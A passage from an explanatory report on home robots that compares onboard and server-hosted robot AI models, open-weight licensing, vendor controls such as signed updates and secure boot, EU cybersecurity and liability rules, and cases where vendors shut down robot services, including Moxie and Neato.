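The team ran each program separately, which makes Thor look better than it would when running several at once. When they ran π0.5 and a mapping program together on the A100, π0.5 took 75% longer to respond. Reserving 90% of the processor for π0.5 cut the slowdown to 3%, but the mapping program then took more than three times as long per image. If a robot maps, plans and handles objects using one onboard computer, those programs would compete for the processor in the same way.

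Adamopoulos and colleagues found a larger advantage for servers. Several VLAs responded up to about three times faster on a server over Wi-Fi 7 than on Thor, even including network time. But they limited Thor to 70 watts. They also had in mind a server inside the factory, so the result doesn't show that a vendor's distant data centre would be as quick. The tape test suggests that a faster response doesn't always make a robot better, though speed might matter more for one that has to catch a falling glass.

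In *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, Parada (2025) compared Google's first on-device version of Gemini Robotics with the full model, whose backbone ran in the cloud. On tests with unfamiliar scenes, instructions and movements, the full model succeeded in about 60% to 75% of attempts and the on-device model in about 52% to 74%. After training on fewer than 100 examples of each of seven difficult tasks, such as zipping a lunch box, the full model averaged 80% and the on-device model about 68%. The best earlier on-device model reached about 53%.

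A household would notice that gap but might accept it in exchange for a robot that works during an internet outage. Another reason for vendors to prefer servers is that many robots can share one. Pohland and colleagues found that a single A100 could respond to four robots at once in 158 milliseconds, nearly as fast as if each had its own Thor. Most home robots are idle for much of the day, so a vendor that hosts the model can buy far fewer processors than if it put one in every robot.

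### A server in the owner's house

The server could also belong to the owner. NVIDIA (2026) supplies GR00T N1.7 with a program that receives camera images and returns movements, and it can run on the robot or on another computer. A community package, *rskill gr00t n17 libero*, stores the model's vision and language part in four-bit form, so it needs about 3 gigabytes of memory on an 8-gigabyte gaming graphics card. In a simulated test it took about 100 milliseconds a step.

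A home server saves the robot's battery without giving the vendor control over the model. A single robot on a quiet Wi-Fi network also avoids most of the network delay, which Pohland and colleagues measured at a few milliseconds on an idle network and tens of milliseconds on a busy one. To run the router test on a robot that uses a home server, the owner disconnects the house from the internet but leaves the Wi-Fi on.

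This works only if the robot's own software accepts commands from the owner's computer. Many home robots accept commands only from the vendor's app or servers, and replacing those can take a lot of work.

### Gemini Robotics On-Device

Google's current on-device model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, controls two-armed robots without a network connection. Parada reported that developers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

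Google DeepMind tested the model on two robots that it had not been trained on before this adaptation. With the most training data, Google DeepMind reports, the model succeeded 53.3% of the time on a pair of inexpensive SO-101 arms, up from 6.7% for the 2025 version, and 75.6% of the time on a robot from the company Dexmate, up from 33.3%. Google DeepMind describes the model as competitive with larger ones on tasks like those in its training, but weak on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints. The model does not cover walking, so a humanoid would need other software for its legs.

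The first on-device model still needed a connection for content safety, which Google handled through its Live API, an online service (Parada, 2025).

A household can't simply download either version. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) restricted the first to "trusted testers", and the company placed the same restriction on the second thirteen months later. If a household got a robot containing the model, the right to copy or retrain the model would depend on agreements between Google and the robot's builder.

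### Models that anyone can download

Several good VLAs have open weights. Xu and colleagues tested three of them, all small enough for Thor: Hugging Face's SmolVLA (0.45 billion parameters), GR00T N1.7 (3.14 billion) and π0.5 (4.14 billion), which Physical Intelligence supports through its openpi code. By late September 2026, people had downloaded one version of π0.5, trained for simulated tasks, more than 174,000 times.

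An open model still has a licence, and its code and weights may have different ones. In *Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*, a developer who wanted to put GR00T in industrial robots noted that the code had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence while the weights had a separate Nvidia licence, and couldn't tell whether commercial use was allowed. Nvidia added a licence for production use with N1.7, according to NVIDIA's *EARLY ACCESS*. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026), a later version trained to pick up and place apples, is licensed for commercial and non-commercial use under the company's Open Model Agreement.

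Permission for commercial use can help even someone who never sells a robot, because a local business can more easily install and adapt the model for her. If Nvidia stopped offering N1.7, the copy she had downloaded to her computer would still run, though the licence would continue to limit what she could do with it.

Open weights also let an owner teach the robot new chores, if she can collect the examples. Infobae reported that GR00T 2 averaged 40% on 50 unpractised tasks without demonstrations, and 95% after five demonstrations of each. The five demonstrations contained less than three minutes of robot data, and the training took about half an hour on one gaming graphics card. Nvidia had chosen the tasks from those on which the model already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations, so the average is a poor guide to how it would do on a task the owner chose. But a hobbyist could manage the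 amount of work involved. Jim Fan, Nvidia's head of robotics, said the company would release the weights of GR00T 2 and Turbo in December 2026.

### Where a model runs and who can replace it

NEO and the humanoid in Nvidia's popcorn test both contain a Thor, so NEO's computer could probably run an open model like Turbo. The owner would still need to adapt the model to NEO's body, find out how to send commands to the motors, and get the robot to accept the new software. The last two depend largely on 1X.

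A vendor can keep control of an onboard model in several ways:

- **Encrypted weights.** The robot stores the weights in scrambled form and unscrambles them with a key that the owner can't read. She can use the model but can't copy it to another robot or retrain it.
- **Licence checks.** The software checks for a valid licence before it starts the model. If the licence has to be renewed online every 30 days, the robot will pass the router test today and may refuse to work next month.
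- **Required activation.** The robot has to register with the vendor before it will work for the first time, and perhaps again after a reset, a major repair or a resale. An owner may not discover this until she replaces a broken part.
- **Signed software.** The robot runs only software that carries the vendor's digital signature. An owner could have GR00T's weights on her desk and a suitable computer in the robot, and still be unable to put one on the other.

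Encryption and signature checks can limit who changes a robot, and licence checks and activation can limit who runs it, even if its models never send anything to a server.

Vendors have understandable reasons for these controls. Training a good VLA is expensive, and a competitor with a usable copy of the weights could sell the same abilities without paying for the training. Vendors can address that risk by encrypting the weights, while still letting the owner delete the model and install a different one.

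Safety is a better argument for restricting replacements, because an untested model could cause a strong arm to hit someone. The vendor could reduce that danger by setting firm limits on speed and force in the low-level controllers, while still letting the owner change the model that runs above them. This wouldn't prevent every accident, since a robot moving slowly and gently can still put a plastic bowl on a hot stove, but it would leave the owner much freer than a ban on all outside models.

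The location of the model and the power to replace it can combine in four ways:

| | The owner can replace the model | Only the vendor can replace the model |
|---|---|---|
| **On the robot** | A research humanoid running GR00T N1.7. It works offline, and its owner can retrain the model. | A robot with encrypted weights and signed software. It can work offline for as long as the vendor's checks allow. |
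| **On a server** | A robot that uses GR00T N1.7 on a computer in the owner's house. It needs the home network, but not the vendor. | A robot whose vendor relies on Gemini Robotics ER 2 for planning. It can't plan if the connection or the service stops. |

Nvidia's reference humanoid gives its owner both advantages. According to IT-Online, researchers also keep control of its data and logs. It is a 150-pound machine for laboratories, but families should have the same rights as researchers.

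For most households, a locked model on the robot would be easier to live with than an open model on a home server, because the locked model works outside Wi-Fi range and no one has to maintain a second computer. But only the open model would let an owner train her robot to make an omelette without waiting for the vendor to allow it.

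## How a vendor changes a robot after it is sold

A vendor can use over-the-air updates to fix a security flaw, add a new chore or impose a new restriction. The system that delivers these updates includes the signature check that can keep an open model off the robot.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a vendor wants to move its robots from version 7 of their software to version 8.

1. The vendor's engineers pack the new software into a file and calculate the file's hash, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one character.
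2. The vendor uses a private key, a secret number that it keeps on a well-protected computer, to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it.
3. The robot downloads the file and the signature, recalculates the hash, and checks that the two match.
4. The robot copies version 8 onto a spare partition, a separate section of its storage, while version 7 keeps running from the main one.
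5. The robot restarts. A small program built permanently into its chip checks the first piece of software to load, using a public key (or a fingerprint of one) that the vendor fixed in the chip at the factory. That software checks the next piece, and so on. Engineers call this chain of checks secure boot.
6. If version 8 fails to start, the robot goes back to version 7. If version 8 works, the robot may record 8 as the lowest version it will accept from then on.

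Robots differ in the details, and a cheap vacuum cleaner may skip some of these steps. A robot that follows all of them runs a piece of software only if

signature is valid, and version ≥ minimum version

The minimum version blocks a rollback, or return to older software. The vendor's signature on version 7 is still valid, so without this block an attacker could reinstall version 7 and exploit a flaw that version 8 fixed. But the block also stops an owner from going back to version 7 if version 8 removed a feature she used.

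### Who holds the signing key

Whoever holds the private key can change the robot's software. The vendor can use it to change a line of code on 10,000 robots overnight. If an owner changes the same line on her own robot, the hash changes and the vendor's signature no longer matches. She can't make a new signature without the private key, and she can't substitute her own public key because the vendor's is fixed in the chip. Even if she finds a way around the signature check, laws on breaking digital locks may forbid her to use it.

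Others can also obtain the signing key without the robot's owner knowing. A company that bought the vendor would normally get the key, and a thief who copied it could sign software that all the vendor's robots would accept. A valid signature proves only that someone with the key signed the file, which may still contain mistakes or malicious code.

Secure boot can still let owners choose their software. Many personal computers check signatures when they start but let their owners add their own keys. A robot vendor could do the same, perhaps requiring someone to press a button inside the casing so that a remote attacker couldn't add a key. The owner could then install an open model and keep the protection against tampering.

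### New weights and new code

An engineer can compare two versions of a program line by line and see, for example, that the maximum gripping force fell from 30 to 20 newtons. Owners rarely get the source code, but the vendor can give them an accurate list of changes. Retraining a vision-language-action (VLA) model can alter billions of numbers, and no single number corresponds to a chore, so even the vendor has to test the new model to find out how the robot's behavior changed. Extra training on glassware might make a robot gentler with cups but worse at opening stiff drawers, and the vendor may miss the second change if it hasn't tested such drawers.

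The owner would struggle to detect such a change herself. Suppose new weights lower a robot's success rate at emptying the dishwasher from 95% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 137

attempts with each version. At one load a day, that means more than four months of records before the update and another four months after it. A vendor that received results from 10,000 robots could measure the same drop in a day. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an owner who may refuse the update still lacks real authority over it.

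A model the size of π0.5 takes up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a vendor might save storage by keeping only the current version on the robot. The owner then couldn't return to the old model even if the robot didn't block rollbacks.

If the model runs on a server, the vendor can replace it without installing anything on the robot. The robot's version number stays the same, and the owner may first notice the change when the robot starts stacking plates differently. If the vendor gets its planning model from another company, that company may decide when to retire the old version.

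| What changes | How the owner can learn what changed | Can she refuse it? | Can she go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code on the robot | The vendor's list of changes | Often, for a while | Only if the robot accepts older versions |
| Weights on the robot | Test results, if the vendor publishes them | Often, for a while | Only if she can also get the old weights |
| Cloud-hosted model | Whatever the vendor announces | No, except by giving up the service | Only if the vendor keeps the old model running |

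Refusing an update on the robot often only postpones it, because the vendor can make its app or servers require the new version. Sometimes owners can't get updates, because US rules can limit whether a foreign vendor may update its robots at all.

### Bambu Lab's restrictive update

One well-documented dispute over a restrictive update involved 3D printers, which, like robots, have motors controlled by software. In January 2025, Bambu Lab's *Firmware Update Introducing New Authorization Control System* announced that the company's X1 printers would soon require official authorisation for "critical printer operations", so unauthorised programs from other companies could no longer perform them.

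3D Printing Industry reported that the operations requiring authorisation included starting a print over the internet or a local network, watching through the printer's camera and setting the temperature. Owners could still print from a memory card without authorisation.

Bambu Lab said that the change would reduce the risk of remote hacking, and argued that a hacker could do serious harm with a printer's moving parts and heating elements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bambu Lab Security Update will remove OrcaSlicer's Access*, the change blocked other companies' programs even on a private home network. The worry about hacking is legitimate, but it doesn't explain why the approval had to come from Bambu Lab when the owner could have approved the programs she trusted.

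When the news broke, owners could avoid the change only by declining the update, according to Hackaday's *New Bambu Lab Firmware Update Adds Mandatory Authorization Control System* (2025). Many objected. Bambu Lab had set the official release for January 23, but later revised its announcement to say only that the release would follow soon. By January 20 the company had promised a way to keep using other programs, according to Frey's *Bambu Lab Responds to Security Update Controversy, Promises 'Developer Mode'* (2025).

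Bambu Lab's *Updates and Third-Party Integration with Bambu Connect* offered printer owners a compromise. They could keep the old firmware, install the new version and send jobs from other programs through a Bambu Lab tool, or turn on Developer Mode, which leaves the printer's local connections open. Owners who use Developer Mode are responsible for their own network security and get no customer support for the mode. The company denied that it would disable printers remotely or make a subscription compulsory, and described the release as a beta test rather than a forced update. Frey's *Bambu Lab’s Controversial ‘Authorization Control’ Hits Budget 3D Printers* reported that the company extended both the restriction and Developer Mode to its cheaper printers in June 2025.

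Owners won back most of what they stood to lose, partly because many of the complaints came from businesses that run large numbers of printers. A household with one humanoid would have less bargaining power. Staying on old firmware also becomes less useful over time. The Rossmann Group wiki, a site run by repair campaigners, pointed out that it doesn't help anyone whose new printer arrives with the restriction already installed. Developer Mode is part of Bambu Lab's firmware, so a later update could remove it.

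### Why robots need updates

Refusing every update because of such cases would be a mistake. People keep finding flaws in software for years after it goes on sale, and every robot running the same version shares them. Once a vendor releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw it repaired, so a robot without the fix becomes easier to attack.

The vendor can send a fix to every connected robot within hours, while recalling thousands of 66-pound machines would take far longer. Fast fixes matter because a hacked vacuum cleaner with a camera can spy on a family, and a hacked humanoid could unlock the front door or turn on the stove. Some flaws are dangerous without any attacker, such as a mistake in the balance controller that makes the robot fall when a child runs past.

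An insecure device can put other people at risk as well as its owner. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices, and criminals used them to knock major websites offline. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the Cyber Resilience Act, even a less critical device can give attackers a way into the network around it. These risks are a good reason to install security fixes automatically, since many people would never install them themselves, but a much weaker reason to bundle new restrictions with the fixes.

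### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires vendors to deal with security flaws throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. The period must last at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time, and the vendor must tell buyers the month and year in which it ends. Consumers get security updates free, and each update must stay available for ten years after its release or until the support period ends, whichever is later. Authorities can fine a vendor that breaks these rules up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

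Consumer products should normally install security updates automatically, but the owner must be able to turn this off easily and to postpone an update. Where technically feasible, the vendor must supply security fixes separately from changes to the product's functions, so that owners don't have to accept a new feature to get a fix.

That last rule might not have helped Bambu Lab's customers, because the company presented the restriction as a security measure. The rule will also be hard to apply to a model's weights. Suppose someone discovers that a printed sticker can trick a robot into switching on a stove. If the vendor fixes this by retraining the model, the new weights may also change how the robot folds towels. The vendor could reasonably argue that it can't separate the two changes.

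The Act gives less protection to an owner who wants to stay on an old version. A vendor that has released a substantially modified version of a software product may fix flaws only in the newest version, as long as users can move to it at no extra cost. Vendors may keep public archives of old software but don't have to. The Act also doesn't require a vendor's servers to keep working with robots whose owners have opted out of updates.

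The Act also covers a vendor's servers if the robot needs them for one of its functions and the vendor designed the software on them or had it designed. A vendor's own cloud-hosted VLA must therefore meet the security requirements, but the owner has no practical way to opt out of changes to it. The Act may not cover a general-purpose planning model that another company developed independently. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (July 2026) announced non-binding advice on where this boundary lies.

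The main rules apply from December 11, 2027. They cover a robot put on the market before then only if it undergoes a substantial modification afterwards. An update that changes the robot's intended purpose could count as a substantial modification.

One part of the Act already applies to older robots too. Since September 11, 2026, a vendor that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. The vendor also has to tell the affected users. The 24-hour deadline also covers severe security incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the vendor's update channel.

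### Liability for a robot the vendor can still change

Under Europe's 1985 product liability rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by proving that a defect had probably arisen after the product went on sale. This defence makes sense for a toaster, which the manufacturer doesn't change after selling it, but it makes less sense for a robot that gets new model weights from its manufacturer every month.

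The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces those rules for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It defines "manufacturer's control" to include the ability to supply software updates, even if the manufacturer doesn't supply any. While a product's software remains within that control, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that a software defect arose after the sale. The same applies if the product lacks an update needed for safety, or if the defect is in an online service that the product needs for one of its functions.

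Suppose a robot is safe when a family buys it in 2027, but in 2029 the vendor installs new weights that make it push a glass door so hard that the door breaks and cuts someone. If the weights made the robot defective, the vendor is liable, even if it took all reasonable care. The directive also treats software developers as manufacturers, so if a separate company supplied the model, the injured person may be able to claim against that company too. A robot that becomes dangerous when its internet connection drops may also count as defective.

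Owners who refuse updates take on some of this risk. The vendor isn't liable for failing to provide a safety update if it supplied one and the owner didn't install it. A court may reduce or refuse compensation to an owner who was hurt because she negligently ignored an update. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the vendor's liability if a security flaw made the robot defective, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

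The directive covers injuries, damage to other property and the loss of personal data, but not damage to the defective product itself or purely financial losses. If an update removes a function, or even leaves the robot useless, the owner has no claim under the directive unless the update also causes a harm the directive covers. She would have to rely on her contract or other consumer law. The directive therefore gives vendors much more reason to avoid dangerous updates than restrictive ones.

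Older robots stay under the 1985 rules, so the date of sale will matter for years. A substantial modification after December 9, 2026 may bring an older robot under the new directive, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The directive also depends on each country passing its own law, and by June 2026 only Hungary had done so. On December 4, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft.

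### Keeping control or giving it up

A vendor that is liable for a robot's software has good reason to keep control of that software, so it can fix flaws quickly and know which version each robot is running. Matheson advised medical and life-science companies to establish who can change each safety-critical digital part of a product. An owner asks a similar question when she checks whether she can change her robot.

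The vendor may also want to block everyone else's software, but it wouldn't have to do so to limit its liability under the European Union's directive. A manufacturer doesn't consent to outside software merely by making it possible to install, so it could let owners replace the model without becoming liable for every model they choose. It would still be liable for defects in its own parts. A business that substantially modified a robot without the vendor's consent and then sold it would take on a manufacturer's liability. An owner who retrained a robot for her own kitchen apparently would not, because this rule covers only people who supply the modified product commercially.

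A vendor may prefer to give up control of a robot when the support period ends. Suppose a vendor sells a robot in January 2028 with five years of support. An injured person can generally bring a claim until January 2038. The vendor stops sending fixes in 2033 but keeps its signing key and update system, and researchers discover a dangerous flaw in 2034. The vendor might be liable for an accident in 2036 because it could still have sent a fix. It would also find it harder to argue that no one could have discovered the flaw while the robot was under its control.

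To end that exposure, the vendor would have to give up its ability to update the robot. It could destroy the private key, after which no one could fix the robot's signed software, or it could send a last update that removes the vendor's public key and lets the owner install her own. Either would appear to end the vendor's control under the directive, although no court has ruled on this. The Cyber Resilience Act encourages vendors to consider releasing their source code when support ends, but it doesn't require them to do so or to unlock the robot.

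## What happens when the vendor withdraws the service

A vendor can switch off its servers long before a robot wears out. How much of the robot still works after that depends on how much it relied on those servers and whether anyone can set up replacements for them.

### Moxie

In 2020 the American company Embodied began selling Moxie, a 15-inch talking robot for children aged five to ten. Some parents of autistic children used it to help with social skills, according to AppleInsider. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* reported that Moxie used face recognition to judge a child's emotions and a cloud-hosted language model to hold conversations. Each conversation therefore cost Embodied money, and its *Moxie Subscription Plan* said parents' fees covered these continuing costs.

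In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because its lead investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the company expected every Moxie, its $799 robot for children, to stop working, probably within days, and that it offered no refunds. Aftermath reported that Embodied was still selling Moxie when it collapsed.

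According to Embodied's *Closing FAQs*, repairs, warranties and the parents' app would also end, and no interactive feature would work offline. Parents who had bought Moxie on credit would have to contact the lender about the remaining balance. If someone bought the company or its assets, Embodied would try to prioritize refunds for purchases from the last 30 days. It also supplied a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children. The terms of service allowed Embodied to end the service at any time without notice, so it did not have to give even those few days' warning.

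Amazon had treated its customers much better a few months earlier. When it ended service for the business version of Astro, a wheeled patrol robot, it refunded the $2,349.99 price and added a $300 credit, according to Popular Science. Amazon could easily afford this, while Embodied had run out of money.

### How OpenMoxie works

Embodied first told owners that nobody could reproduce its cloud services locally. Later in December, it announced that former members of its technical team were trying to do so, as OSnews reported. The result was OpenMoxie, a server program that runs on a family's own computer. The robot connects to it over the home Wi-Fi. OpenMoxie uses an OpenAI language model for conversation, through an account that the family sets up and pays for.

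A Moxie that uses OpenMoxie still fails the router test, because it can't hold a conversation without the internet. But the family now has its own contract with the model's supplier. Embodied also promised to release the code, so a programmer could adapt OpenMoxie to use a different model, perhaps one running in the house.

To switch from Embodied's servers to OpenMoxie, a Moxie robot first needed an over-the-air update that let it accept a new server address, which the owner showed it as a QR code on a computer screen. The robot could download that update only while Embodied's servers were running. According to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, owners had to install version 24.10.803, which could take up to an hour, and the servers would close by January 30, 2025.

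Chris, who helps run a forum for robot owners, wrote in the thread *Moxie Christmas Miracle* that the new program was due on January 17. Families then had 13 days to get the update from Embodied and set it up. One owner in the thread couldn't connect a Moxie to Wi-Fi the day before the deadline. Another had moved house and heard about the updates too late. Chris thought that any Moxie in use until late February probably had the right software, so the servers may have stayed up a little longer than planned. A Moxie that had spent those weeks in its box probably missed the update.

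Volunteers might eventually have got the robots working without Embodied's help, but they would have had to work out the messages that the robots and their servers exchanged and get past any signature check protecting the software. Embodied's former staff already knew how the system worked, and the company could still send an update to every connected robot. The rescue therefore depended on Embodied choosing to help its customers when it had no money, and on engineers willing to do the work after the company had failed.

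### What OpenMoxie asks of a family

In a second thread, *Setting Up OpenMoxie for Your Moxie Robot*, Chris listed 20 steps for installing the program on a new MacBook. They included installing Docker, which runs packaged server software, typing commands into a terminal, and giving OpenAI a payment card. Chris had to reinstall Docker several times. The robot failed to connect until Chris replaced the computer's name with the computer's IP address, the number that identifies it on the home network. When that number later changed, Moxie lost its connection again.

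nextgordongekko, in *Moxie needs help*, described setting up a second-hand Moxie for a son. The robot and the computer were on different Wi-Fi bands, and a firewall was blocking Docker. Embodied no longer had any support staff, so this parent got help from the forum. These accounts come from people determined enough to post about the problem, and many other families presumably gave up.

According to Aaron in *What Happens When Robots Die?*, OpenMoxie restored conversation, the daily missions and the reading activities. Chris got two robots working, but their animated animal masks were gone, and trying to change their faces produced an error. The computer also has to be on whenever a child wants to play. Owners who could manage the software did gain more control over the robot. Chris could put Moxie into a permanent chat mode, without regular prompts to start a mission, which Embodied had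 never offered.

Chris put off buying a laptop and missed the last chance to transfer the robots' mission progress saved on Embodied's servers. A family can recover the robot and still lose its record of their child's progress.

### Neato

Neato made robot vacuum cleaners, which rely on a server much less than talking robots do. The German company Vorwerk bought Neato in 2017 and closed it in 2023. Vorwerk kept 14 people in Milan to maintain the cloud service for at least five more years, according to heise online's *Vorwerk subsidiary Neato shuts down cloud server, hoovers lose functions*. On October 6, 2025, less than halfway through that period, Neato announced it was shutting the service down.

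Neato's vacuums still clean when someone presses the start button. But owners can no longer start them remotely, set schedules or mark areas to avoid, according to Engadget's *Shuttered robot vacuum maker Neato is ending cloud services sooner than planned*. Some owners had connected their vacuums to Home Assistant, a free program for controlling household devices, but this didn't help because the connection also relied on Neato's cloud, according to Home Assistant's *Neato Botvac*. One owner said in heise online's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud* that his two vacuums were now worth €18 each.

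Vorwerk told heise online that legal and technical requirements for data protection and cybersecurity had increased since 2023, and that Neato's outdated software no longer met them. The concern is legitimate because the servers could control machines inside people's homes, but it justifies closing the servers more than it justifies leaving owners with only a button. A vacuum needs a clock to follow a schedule, and it could in principle store its own map. Vorwerk could have looked for a way to let owners control their vacuums over the home network, as Embodied did with far less money.

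Owners petitioned Vorwerk to restore the service, publish the source code, or at least let the vacuums work with open platforms such as Home Assistant. Vorwerk replied that it had considered publishing the code but had decided against it for now. It said it would have to separate out intellectual property, resolve legal questions about vacuums still under warranty, and account for overlaps with its other products.

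The petition's organiser, Alexander Schöcke, delivered 5,456 signatures to Vorwerk on March 19, 2026, and described the meeting in openPetition's *Vorwerk need to stop destroying working hardware! Keep Neato Robotics cloud alive!* (2025). Vorwerk's representatives told him that moving the service to a new system was impossible. Schöcke, a software developer, thought it was a question of effort and money. He also pointed out that Neato and Vorwerk vacuums had similar firmware. One representative replied that this was true only of early models and that the products had since developed separately. If so, the overlap with other Vorwerk products is a weak reason to withhold the code for Neato's later models.

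Owners got much further once a regulator became involved. In April 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026) inspected Vorwerk's Italian offices and opened an investigation into unfair commercial practices. It argued that switching off a working device's software radically changes the product's nature, features and value. Within days, Vorwerk offered a free new vacuum, the Kobold VR7, to European customers who had bought a Neato since May 2023 and had actively used its cloud features. Schöcke had bought his too early to qualify. Neato Robotics' *Vorwerk launches voluntary exchange program for Neato customers in Europe* described the offer as voluntary and not legally required.

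On November 19, the Italian Competition Authority closed the case by making a broader offer binding. The offer covers consumers across Europe who bought a Neato on or after October 1, 2020. Owners of the D8, D9 and D10 get a VR7, while owners of the older D4, D6 and D7 get a €500 voucher for certain Vorwerk products. They have until March 31, 2027 to apply, according to APA-OTS's *Neato erweitert Kompensationsprogramm für Kundinnen und Kunden in ganz Europa* (2026). Vorwerk must also provide the VR7 with digital services and security updates for ten years.

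The settlement is generous to owners who just want a working vacuum, and a binding ten-year commitment is worth more than the five-year promise Vorwerk broke. But owners have to return their old machines, and the replacements also depend on Vorwerk's servers for some functions. Because the case was settled, the authority never decided whether the shutdown was illegal.

Vacuula, a volunteer project, lets owners control Neato vacuums by adding a small Wi-Fi board that connects to the serial interface, a simple data connection inside the machine. Unlike OpenMoxie, it didn't need a final update from the vendor. For some other brands, free software called Valetudo replaces the vendor's cloud.

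### Jibo, Vector and Roomba

Jibo was an $899 social robot that reached customers in 2017. The company that made it ran out of money the next year, and in March 2019 the robots began playing a message that the servers would soon be shut down. The Japanese company NTT later bought the technology, but aimed it at healthcare and education.

Anki, which made a small desktop robot called Vector, closed in 2019. Vector could move around and react to people without a server but needed one to understand most voice commands. Digital Dream Labs bought the product, kept the service going and introduced a subscription. It also sold software that let owners run the voice service at home, and volunteers made a free alternative.

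Many Roomba owners feared something similar in 2025, as iRobot ran short of money. Consumer Reports' *Your Smart Devices Don’t Have to Die Young* warned that without a buyer willing to support the app and cloud, Roombas might lose many of their abilities or stop working. That December, iRobot filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which under US law lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. The company said it expected no disruption to the app or product support, according to WBUR (2025).

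The buyer, Picea, already made most of iRobot's products and exchanged about $190 million in loan claims for full ownership, according to ElevenFlo. On January 23, 2026, iRobot (2026) announced that the sale was complete and that it had set up a US subsidiary to look after customers' data. Picea had good reason to keep the app running, since owners whose Roombas had stopped working would be unlikely to buy another.

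| Robot | What ran in the cloud | What survived | Who rescued it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moxie | Conversation, missions and the parents' app | Nothing interactive without OpenMoxie | Embodied's former staff, then volunteers |
| Neato vacuums | App control, schedules and maps | Cleaning at the press of a button | Volunteers. Vorwerk compensated many European owners |
| Jibo | Much of its speech and content | Little of use to a household | No one, for most households. NTT bought the technology for other markets |
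| Vector | Most voice commands | Movement and simple reactions, with voice commands after the sale | Digital Dream Labs and volunteers |
| Roomba | App control, schedules and maps | The full service | Picea, its main manufacturer |

The Roomba and Vector services continued because a buyer expected to make money from them. A humanoid whose planning model runs in the cloud would be closer to Moxie than to a Roomba, because it would be expensive to support after sales stopped and of little use without that support.

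### Cutting off one customer

A vendor can also withdraw service from one customer's robot while other customers' robots keep working. The most ordinary reason is an unpaid bill. For example, the owner of a Realbotix humanoid has to keep paying for its configuration app. This arrangement is fair if the customer knew the price in advance and the vendor can't raise it much. Otherwise, the vendor could demand a higher fee by threatening to withdraw service from a robot the customer has already bought.

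Theft is a more sympathetic reason to disable a machine. In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol, according to a Ukrainian businessman who spoke to CNN. They sent some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The thieves couldn't turn on the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely.

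A family might want the same protection against theft for a $20,000 humanoid, but the vendor doesn't need to control the lock. Many smartphones, once erased, can't be set up again without the owner's password. A robot could work the same way, with the owner deciding when to lock it and keeping a recovery code at home. If only the vendor can lock and unlock it, a mistake or a stolen vendor password could disable a robot that hasn't been stolen.

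A company may also withdraw its service because of what a customer does with it. In January 2025, OpenAI cut off a developer known as STS 3D, who had connected its voice model to a motorised rifle. In one video he told the system that he was under attack from the front left and front right, and the gun turned and fired. OpenAI's policies forbid customers from using its services to develop weapons.

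OpenAI was right to cut off the developer, and a home robot's vendor should be able to stop hosting a model for someone who uses it to hurt people. But the cutoff had limited effect, because the developer kept the gun and the motors, and a small model that anyone can download can turn a spoken direction into an angle. Cutting off a customer is more effective when the task needs a large cloud-hosted model.

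Withdrawing service can also punish the wrong person. In 2023, Amazon locked a customer in Baltimore out of his account for about a week after a delivery driver reported hearing a racist remark from his doorbell. The customer said nobody had been home and the doorbell had played an automated greeting. He lost access to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, but could still control many of his lights and other devices locally. If a humanoid robot depended on the same kind of account, a similar mistake could cut off all its cloud-hosted abilities. A vendor should therefore have to give its reasons and offer a quick appeal, and should not disable functions that run on the robot itself unless there is an immediate danger.

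Governments, too, can order a company to withdraw a model, even if neither the company nor its customers have done anything wrong.

### Telling buyers when support will end

In 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission checked the product web pages of 184 connected devices. On 163 of the pages (89%), the vendor didn't disclose how long it would provide software updates. The staff warned that this omission could break warranty law in some cases, and that a vendor could also be liable if it misled customers about how long a product would remain usable.

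Several governments have since required more disclosure. Since April 2024, vendors of connected products in the United Kingdom have had to publish the minimum time they will provide security updates, although the law doesn't say how long that must be. Under a European Union directive that countries had to apply from September 27, 2026, shops must tell buyers how long a product will get free software updates, if the producer has told them. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require at least five years of security updates for most products.

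These rules mainly concern updates, and a vendor can keep its promise to update a robot while closing the server that stores its maps. A useful label would give a separate date for the cloud service and list what the robot can do without it, for example "Security updates until 2033, cloud service until 2030, cleans and follows schedules offline."

Some US states have considered requiring a warning as well. A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2026 proposed that vendors disclose how long they will support a connected product, notify customers before support ends, and explain which functions will stop working. Notice gives families time to save their data or install a last update. But a vendor could obey such a law and still make a three-year-old robot unusable by ending its service.

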